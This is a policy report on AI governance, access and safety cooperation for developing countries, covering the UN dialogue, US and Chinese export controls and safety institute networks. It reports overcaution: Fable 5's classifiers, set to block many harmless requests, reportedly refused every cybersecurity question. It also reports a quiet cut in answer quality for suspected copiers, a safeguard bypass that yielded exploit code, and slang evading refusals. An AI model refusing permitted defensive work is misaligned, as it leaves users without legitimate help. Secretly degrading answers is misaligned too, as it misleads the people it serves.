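On the second day, delegates in the safety session used *interoperability* to mean rules and tests that work together without being identical. A facilitator compared it to a plug adapter. Interoperability determines whose tests are accepted. The quotations below come from the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, which garbles some names.

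Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session, opened by saying that "the world does not need more AI principles". She wanted a common way to prove that countries and companies follow the ones they have. She was concerned that whoever owns the computing power also produces the evidence, and so has more influence over which risks to measure, which languages to test and whose certificates to trust.

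Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability" as a goal for the second Dialogue. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. They would later work towards accepting one another's tests and audits. For instance, if Singapore had tested a medical tool, a regulator in San José could read the results and check only what differed for Costa Rican clinics and patients.

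Bogantes Zamora would let countries phase in these measures according to their means. She pointed out that 5G networks reached 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa, and that Africa received 3% of the world's data-centre investment in 2024. A reporting system that needs fast connections and specialist staff would work badly in many of the places where it might be most useful.

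Even the modest first step would be difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described an attempt to use AI to match rules from different jurisdictions. "Transparency" in one international standard required developers to be able to explain a model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it required keeping logs and other evidence. A company could meet one requirement and fail the other, so a shared vocabulary would not be enough.

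Pakistan's delegate objected to a few states and companies setting safety standards through bodies in which most countries have no voice. The delegate wanted the UN to develop these standards, with all countries taking part as equals. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," the delegate said, and also called for shared tools and pooled expertise so that developing countries could check companies' assurances themselves.

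Pakistan made the clearest attempt in the session to combine safety and development. In its view, the ability to test AI is part of safety, so a rich state that wants safer AI should help poorer ones gain that ability. The argument works well for a hospital tool or a credit-scoring system that a country plans to use. It is less convincing for frontier models, because a hundred countries do not each need a laboratory to test for biological-weapons risks. Countries without one still need a reason to trust results from the few laboratories that exist, and a regional testing body or a seat on a joint one might provide it.

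South Africa was more positive about existing rules. Its delegate credited the EU's AI Act and principles from the OECD and the G7 with establishing a common baseline, but thought AI had since moved on, including into defence, and that the main need was for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance". South Africa also accepted that pursuing digital sovereignty, though legitimate, could leave countries with separate and uneven standards. This is a difficulty for governments that want both full control over their own rules and easy access to foreign technology.

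Several other countries also tried to distinguish compatible rules from uniform ones. Brazil defended each state's right to its own regulations and did not want developing countries to be mere "rule takers". Ethiopia supported common terms and standards but not a single global law. Bangladesh went further than either on enforcement. It asked for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards, and for supervised schemes in which start-ups could test products without heavy costs.

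An EU official, Leonardo Cervera Navas, preferred the example of aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Aviation also shows the risk of common rules. The EU bans airlines from some countries whose authorities cannot supervise them properly, and many of those countries are poor. A common AI standard could similarly shut a Kenyan company with a safe product out of foreign markets because Kenya had too few accredited auditors. Common rules would therefore be fair only if they came with money for inspectors.

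UK minister Seema Malhotra described the AI Security Institute's testing work and a separate aid programme that supports 13 AI laboratories and aims to build tools in more than 40 African languages. Running the two in parallel does not by itself give African laboratories a role in the testing.

Geetha Raju of an Indian centre for responsible AI could not attend because of visa problems, so a colleague read Raju's statement. African representatives in Geneva also complained about visa problems. Botswana and Togo were on the list of speakers but did not respond when the chairs called them. At a side event described by Global Network Initiative, participants complained that UN talks on AI still offered symbolic inclusion rather than real influence, and did not make clear how contributions affected the results.

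### What did the co-chairs conclude?

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. Their summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for sustainable development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology.
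- Governments and companies must protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for all of them to meet.

Two of the four are mainly about development. None mentions frontier AI or loss of human control. The co-chairs' wording does not include the word "safety", even though most non-governmental groups had put safety first in the consultation before the meeting. Protecting children is the most specific safety goal on the list, and probably the easiest for governments to accept.

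The co-chairs' list recorded where they heard agreement, and delegates did not negotiate the text line by line. It shows which subjects a universal meeting could handle in two days, and these did not include limits on the most capable models. That omission does not amount to a vote against frontier safety, since countries may care a great deal about dangerous models and still disagree about who should set the limits.

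Governments will try again to reach agreement when the UN Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, recommends that the next co-chairs work towards common understandings on priority areas. It argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes demanding agreements harder to reach. Costa Rica's proposal may have a better chance than most because it asks for common forms and definitions before common rules.

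### The Paris Call and the secretary-general's deadline

Two months after the co-chairs' summary, a much smaller group tried to move faster. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

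The Paris Call puts safety back at the centre of a French initiative less than two years after France moved away from it. Its small membership should make it easier to carry out, but it leaves out the two leading AI powers and nearly all developing countries. The incident alerts could still help countries outside the group if the signatories passed them on. A bank in Lusaka, for example, would benefit from an alert about a new kind of attack. In Geneva, an adviser from the United Arab Emirates had warned that when a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn from it.

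On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The proposal is far more ambitious than anything in the co-chairs' summary. The timetable is tight because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and the only scheduled Dialogue takes place about halfway through the one-year period.

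Developing countries will probably want to know what such a framework offers them besides duties. In Geneva, Guterres called for both safety and "locked-in access" for developing countries, and his successor may need both to win broad support. A framework that covered only risk would be simpler to draft, but many governments would have less reason to spend scarce staff time on it.

### What have governments carried out?

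Governments have kept several of their promises, mainly those that required a new body or a report:

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Build public capacity to test frontier models (Bletchley) | The UK and the United States set up safety institutes |
| Study frontier risks together (Bletchley) | Experts published an interim report in 2024 and full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Connect safety institutes (Seoul) | A network formed and ran joint tests, including in Kiswahili |
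| Propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris (Seoul) | The Paris statement contained none |
| Launch a public-interest AI platform (Paris) | Current AI began with $400 million from France, charities and companies |
| Widen access to AI resources (New Delhi) | Governments took note of a voluntary charter with no budget |
| Create a scientific panel and a dialogue (UN) | The Panel reported and the Dialogue met in July 2026 |

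Safety promises have a better record than development promises, partly because they were cheaper and easier to keep. The UK could pay its own testers, and had already set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. Building capacity in Malawi means sending money, equipment or experts abroad while aid budgets are falling. A minister can also open an institute within months, whereas a reliable electricity supply for a data centre may take a decade to build.

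Current AI is the main exception among the summit promises. Its $400 million is a substantial sum for public-interest projects, but it is less than half of one percent of the €109 billion that France announced for its own AI sector at the same summit. The large sums announced in Paris and New Delhi are mostly commercial investments, which may create jobs and infrastructure in France and India but do not pay for a regulator in Lomé or computing time for researchers in Dhaka.

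The UN has a similar gap between agreement and funding. The co-chairs' summary calls investment "essential", but its four areas of convergence name no donor, amount or date. Aid programmes such as Britain's pay for work in developing countries, but the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits do not oblige any government to continue them.

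## What access do the United States and China offer, and how do safety restrictions limit it?

The United States mostly sells access to AI, while China gives more of it away. American companies offer the strongest models over the internet, where the company or the US government can withdraw them at short notice. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. These are hard to withdraw once downloaded, though a country still needs chips and electricity to run them. New restrictions in 2026 mainly affected what American companies offer, and in October China proposed some of its own.

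### Four routes to AI

A country that builds no frontier models can rent access to them, download open-weight models, buy chips, or have a foreign company run a data centre for it. These options leave outsiders with different degrees of control.

| Route | Who can cut it off | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use over the internet | The AI company or its home government | Nothing once the account closes |
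| Open-weight models | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded, but the developer can stop publishing new ones | A working model that slowly falls behind |
| Bought chips | The exporting government, for future orders | The chips it has, until they wear out |
| Foreign-run data centre | The operator or its home government | A building, and perhaps nobody able to run it |

Countries combine these routes. A health ministry can download a Chinese model that nobody can recall, then run it on the cloud of an American company that can close the ministry's account. Africa stores most of its data offshore, under foreign control and regulation, according to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center for Prosperity and Entrepreneurship. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) warns that even local data centres may "reproduce dependency under the language of sovereignty" if outside firms finance, own or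 operate them.

In draft policies published since January 2025, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya all describe dependence on large American firms as a strategic vulnerability, according to Developments Today's *A sovereignty push is colliding with infrastructure reality*. South Africa reached a similar conclusion in a draft policy, but withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools used to write it had generated some fake citations.

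### What does the United States offer?

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to get other countries to build on American technology. Companies bundle infrastructure, software tools and models into systems that a foreign customer can use straight away. The government gives the companies it selects faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). These benefits go to the sellers. Cheaper credit may lower the price for a buyer in Ghana, but the programme gives that buyer no right to continuing supply.

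Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, had 24 signatories after its June summit. Its declaration is nonbinding and guarantees no member any chips. Brookings reports that the State Department then offered to fund three projects at $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a system that speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by tracking where they come from. A pilot in Panama's ports comes first. The system could help a country that exports minerals or handles cargo, but it would not give a university in Lusaka any computing time.

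Pax Silica members do not have to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined in June, and its president attended the opening of China's World AI Conference in Shanghai three weeks later.

Chips usually come with more conditions than models. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, chiefly to limit their military and intelligence uses. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and capped sales to most of them, including nearly all developing ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing from that period by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed several options, including new controls on smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia and an end to the exceptions for small orders.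 Ending those exceptions would have affected universities and start-ups in poorer countries, which buy chips in small numbers.

The chip controls also became partly commercial in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

### How did the June 2026 order work?

*Staged release* means giving a new model to a small group first and to everyone else later, if at all. It lets companies that maintain important software fix its weaknesses before attackers have the same model. Anthropic began such a programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

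On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like attempted cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a user who found a way around them would probably reach only low-risk work.

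Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls covering every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to an earlier request to pause the release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that even the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, lost access.

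Anthropic describes the evidence differently. It says Amazon researchers got Fable 5, rather than Mythos, to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, much weaker models could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them.

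The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method that Amazon found, but it interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

The order caused little direct loss for most users in developing countries, because it named two models that had been on sale for three days and older models remained available. Semafor nonetheless reports massive disruption for foreign companies and governments. The damage to confidence may last longer. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the United States showed it could cut off foreign access at any time without having to disclose why. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the effect with that of Edward Snowden's 2013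 revelations about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives then, and some of the distrust remains. About 46 governments are already funding their own AI projects.

One lobbyist told Axios that the order could be a one-off. It was the only order of its kind that summer, but the government also intervened in the next big release. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a general launch. Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a company can hardly treat such a request as voluntary after watching Anthropic lose its models.

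The government finished its framework for new models in August but did not publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Without answers, Bangladesh's finance ministry, for example, cannot tell whether or how it could ever qualify for early access.

### Who could use the strongest cyber models?

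Access spread outward from the United States, mostly to its allies:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, mainly American technology companies and banks, along with US agencies and the UK's AI Security Institute. British banks followed at the end of the month |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
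| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public worldwide |

Anthropic didn't publish the full list of partners. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, the June group included organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, eight other European countries, Japan, South Korea and India. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. India is the only developing country on that list. The list may be incomplete, since it has 15 countries and Anthropic said there were more.

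US allies were not guaranteed access either. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of talks, and that the EU lost it days later. By July, Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the most capable cyber models, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

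OpenAI ran a similar programme, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission and to defenders whose identity it had verified, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The article concludes that the rest of the world had no access to such capabilities, and raises the concern that most governments and central banks will come to depend on American firms for their security.

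Anthropic's method of choosing partners partly explains the list. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited staff, but it works against small countries. An attack on Zambia's entire power grid, for example, would affect about 20 million people. The dollar thresholds that Ireri and colleagues criticise work against small countries in much the same way.

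Countries outside the programme still gain when its members publish fixes for widely used software. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But members have probably not examined software that a bank in Lusaka, for example, wrote for itself. FinDev Gateway (2026), a site on financial services for poor people, doubts that the protection will reach microfinance lenders and mobile money operators, and expects developing countries to fall further behind on cyber risk.

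The public release of Fable 5 doesn't close this gap, because its classifiers block work that defenders need to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* notes complaints in June that the model refused every cybersecurity question and passed users to a weaker model. A trusted American bank could therefore ask Mythos 5 to attack the bank's own systems to find weak points, while a bank in Lusaka that asked Fable 5 to do the same would have been refused. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that this will become a general pattern, with different countries receiving different versions of the same American system.

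### What does China offer?

China mainly offers open-weight models, training, and a new international organisation. At the UN meetings in Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives presented the models and training to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries. The heads of the leading American laboratories stayed away. Semafor calls the approach "token diplomacy", because China now supplies tokens, the output of AI models, where it once supplied ports and railways.

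Open-weight models suit many developing countries. A university can adapt one to a local language without asking permission, keep patients' data on its own machines, and continue using the model after a dispute with the supplier. Even so, the officials Semafor interviewed were cautious. Tanzania, where Chinese firms built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans, is developing a sovereign model that local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

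One reason for their caution is that the developers publish the weights but rarely the training data. Some Chinese models also follow the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. An economic agency studying the chip industry, for instance, might get answers that favour China's position on Taiwan. American models have biases too, and users can at least modify an open-weight model to change its behaviour. That takes skilled staff, so this option is more useful in India than in the Central African Republic, which has far fewer AI engineers.

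The State Department told Semafor that China's promises of partnership give way to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. This is a fair warning about data centres and networks, which need repairs and upgrades from the supplier, but a much weaker objection to a downloaded model, which can run on American chips. The specialist Kyle Chan instead argues that China's AI diplomacy does not yet have much substance.

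In July, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Shanghai conference's closing text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the organization will have its headquarters in the city, be open to every country, and help the Global South develop, use and govern AI. Its principles include equality and respect for sovereignty. The statement gives no budget and attaches no safety obligations to membership. The lack of obligations will appeal to governments worried about conditions, but they will also want to know what they would receive.

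### What does China say about safety?

The Shanghai statement is more explicit about the dangers of frontier AI than the New Delhi declaration of five months earlier. It says that AI must always remain under human control, and warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It calls for global emergency arrangements, and for leading companies to research prudently and build guardrails into large models. It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace the agents' actions.

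The chair's statement is not a treaty and binds no one. It describes open source as a vital path to inclusive AI and also calls on companies to ensure that frontier models are safe to deploy. These goals conflict because a user who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, and the statement does not resolve the conflict. It says only that companies should develop open source "in a responsible manner" and that their "independent choices" are respected, which presumably include the choice to stop publishing.

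President Xi Jinping put more emphasis on access in his speech at the conference. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an obvious reference to American controls. Speakers from poorer countries were also concerned about early restrictions. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

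Three months later China proposed export controls of its own. The draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

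The American order of June stopped foreigners from using two models over the internet. China's draft does almost the reverse, covering the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A hospital in Karachi could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in the hospital's own data centre. The draft therefore still allows online access, which is the kind Beijing could most easily cut off later.

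The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect models that developing countries have downloaded. New open-source exports would still need a license, though the process would be simpler than usual. Beijing could use that process to block the release of its best models if it decided they were too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

### The dispute over open-weight models

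American politicians and companies argued in July over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong model. The outcome matters to developing countries because many of their developers build on these models.

The safety argument for limits is that a developer cannot step in once it has published a model's weights. Anthropic, by contrast, could still withdraw its hosted models in June. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American controls can do little about a model that a company in Beijing has already put online. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and are outside the reach of American export law.

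American companies' positions on restricting open-weight models roughly matched what they sell. Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, organised an open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they were missing. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick, a longtime critic of technology regulation, thinks the limits it supports would come close to one.

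Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a different objection, to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote. His objection is to copying, so it would apply equally to a harmless model.

### Do safety restrictions protect incumbents?

The June order took Anthropic's two newest products off the market for more than two weeks and gave Chinese rivals a selling point. It fits poorly with critics' frequent suspicion that AI restrictions exist to protect the leading companies. Anthropic had also chosen in April not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, although many customers would have paid for it. It said this was because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

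A smaller episode is better evidence of commercial motives. On 11 June Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The company may have had a safety reason, since a copy might lack the original's safeguards. But hiding the limit did not make anyone safer, and a paying customer in Accra could have received worse answers without knowing why.

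The government acted in June mainly for security, to deny rival states an advantage. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports concern about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The order's wording also suggests this motive, since it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a hospital's security team in Nairobi. A measure aimed purely at safety would have restricted users based on what they were doing, as the classifiers do, rather than on their nationality.

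Defenders of restrictions point out that a powerful model can be misused anywhere. Google has already reported that a criminal group used AI to find a flaw in software. Because attackers can hide their location, a company cannot safely open Mythos to everyone in Zambia while closing it to everyone in Russia. These risks justify checking who users are and what they want the model for, but not excluding whole countries whose banks and hospitals could pass the same checks.

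Restrictions also work only for a while. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag of open-weight models in October at about the lower end of that range. By 18 November the head of a technology company had told a panel that open-source models had reached Mythos's level, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026). That is one executive's opinion, but its timing, seven months after Glasswing began, fits Epoch AI's estimate.

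Staged release therefore gave defenders a head start of roughly half a year. The companies in Glasswing could use Mythos during that time to repair their systems. A mobile money operator in Tanzania could install the fixes that others published, but it had no comparable tool for checking its own code. It can now download a capable model to do this, but attackers gained the same access at about the same time.

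## How is harm reduction built into cooperation programmes?

Cooperation programmes reduce harm mainly by funding safety research, training local testers and agreeing on how to test AI. The networks among them have so far produced more guidance and plans than tested systems in everyday use. None of them can keep an unsafe product off the market, so their work protects patients or borrowers only if a government or company acts on it.

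| Programme | Members | Main task | Results so far | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Common ways to test models | Joint tests, a first best-practice guide | The UK coordinates |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Southeast Asian governments | Shared research and safeguards | A declaration and a choice of headquarters | Malaysia |
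| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civic groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Studies of AI in real use | Five projects begun or planned, a safety report announced | Five founding organisations, with Indian government backing |
| AI for Development | Canadian and British funders, 13 laboratories | Research, skills and policy | Laboratories, including a safety hub in Cape Town | The funders and host universities |

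### The international network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member and the only developing country. India has set up a safety institute but is not on the list.

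The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members dropped "safety" from the name after talks in San Diego, where the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

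Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the launch of the international AI safety network in San Francisco (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). He hoped the network would avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation" (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Kenya therefore presented its membership partly as a way to protect development.

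Membership does not seem to include a right to inspect unreleased models. AISI describes shared methods, meetings and guidance. A member that wants early access presumably still needs the developer's agreement, which the UK had for Mythos Preview. A Kenyan team can test open-weight models and products already on sale, but so can a university outside the network. Thigo complained in New Delhi that model evaluation "assumes access" and that many colleagues must examine models from the outside, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Thigo also pointed to shortages of computing power and of people trained in *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a system fail.

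The joint test that included Kiswahili is the best example of what membership offers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which were well behind the frontier by the time the results came out. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which are now public through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing toolkit. A researcher in Tanzania, which is not a member, could therefore run the Kiswahili prompts on a newer model.

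Vij and colleagues found literal translations insufficient and recommend adapting prompts to each culture. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said in New Delhi that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently. A model that refuses a dangerous request in textbook Kiswahili may not refuse the same request in Nairobi slang.

The members completed their first best-practice guide around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. It explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep records, and it is meant for outside evaluators, so people in non-member countries can use it. Two shorter papers by members are especially relevant to poorer countries. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole system instead of the model alone. France's paper advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests. For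 example, a health ministry choosing between two triage tools needs to know which one misses fewer emergencies, and can skip an expensive assessment of everything else the models do.

AISI lists what the network has published but doesn't say whether any developer or ministry changed its practice as a result. That would be hard to measure so soon after the first guide appeared.

*Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya also dealt directly with a developer in September 2026, signing a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications days after the company's threat report had named the country. Such an agreement could give Kenyan testers the early access that the network does not provide, if the two sides wrote that into it, but that access would depend on one company's goodwill.

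### Regional pooling in Southeast Asia and Africa

Some developing countries are planning their own AI safety institutes, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South* compares existing and upcoming ones to help them. But Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab thinks many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have one soon. Those countries could instead pool staff and equipment across a region.

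The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has gone furthest. Its leaders adopted a declaration on an AI safety network in October 2025. The network's planned tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). Digital ministers endorsed the plan in January 2026 and agreed to base its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026).

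The network took longer to start than some had expected. *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025) predicted a headquarters early in 2026, with a governing council of senior officials. On 18 July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish the network formally "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*), so it had no work of its own to evaluate by then.

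The network's main uncertainties are funding and enforcement. The leaders left ministers to find a sustainable way to fund it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has warned that standards are not put into practice without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The network would coordinate national bodies, so a Cambodian clinic would still depend on Cambodian officials to remove a faulty tool. ASEAN's commitment on commerce is firmer. Kao described its digital economy agreement, due for signing in November, as legally binding, while the safety network is based on a declaration.

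Singapore could connect the two networks, since it is the only ASEAN country in the international one. The joint test it led also covered Malay, the national language of Malaysia and Brunei. Staff in Kuala Lumpur could adapt the test's prompts for local banks and hospitals.

Outside partners will probably help. In *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, MyDIGITAL expects foreign governments, companies and universities to contribute training and research, and ASEAN reports that Kao proposed working with Japan through the network. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommends red-team exercises with large technology companies, so that countries with little expertise can learn to defend themselves. These exercises could be very useful, but a safety body that relies on companies for training may find it awkward to criticise their products.

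In Africa, pooling is still mostly at the proposal stage. Orembo wants a regional institution under the African Union, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI Safety Institute. Ireri and colleagues put the cost of running tests at $72,000 a year per country, which is a rather high estimate. At that rate, the African Union's 55 members would together spend about $4 million a year if each worked alone, excluding salaries. Much of that would be spent on repeating the same tests. A shared institute could test a widely used model once in Hausa or Kiswahili, and each country could then check what differed locally.

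A single institute would still be far from most of the people it served, and its host country might have too much influence over it. Thigo advised the Global South Network to set up regional nodes because Africa has 54 countries, and an African Union institute could do the same.

Eswatini has started with a national standards centre. The centre aims to protect consumers, reduce dependence on outside assessments and help African businesses adopt AI responsibly, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. A country of little more than a million people cannot test every model alone, so the centre will probably have to specialise or share the work with its neighbours.

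### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research groups can often begin before governments have agreed on a secretariat. Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps launched the Global South Network during the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They want to study AI where people use it. Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

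- *Multilingual benchmarks:* tests of how well AI works in different languages.
- *Gender:* a classification of gender-related harms, to support a better database of incidents.
- *Procurement:* guidance to help governments use their buying power.
- *Evaluation methods:* better ways to assess AI, starting with its effects on jobs.
- *Health information:* a study of whether language models give clinicians what they need.

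Speakers at the launch gave examples of what such projects might find. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who is from Malawi, described a pregnant woman who reports that her waters have broken. Translated literally from the local language, her words mean that she has "thrown away water", so a system might miss a medical emergency. Chair described a farming tool with a male-sounding voice, which could make matters worse in a community with a lot of violence against women. A benchmark could catch the translation problem fairly easily, but identifying the problem with the voice would require talking to the women first.

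Procurement may be the most useful of the five because government buyers could penalise companies for unsafe AI, giving them a financial reason to fix what the other projects find. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

The network has also announced a Global South AI Safety Report and plans to publish the first edition before the 2027 summit in Switzerland, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). It will cover how AI is spreading, which harms depend on local conditions, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Thigo had asked for a report like this at the launch. In December 2025, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended a similar review that would also document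 useful applications. Including these applications would help ministers weigh a tool's benefits against its risks, but it would make the report longer and harder to finish.

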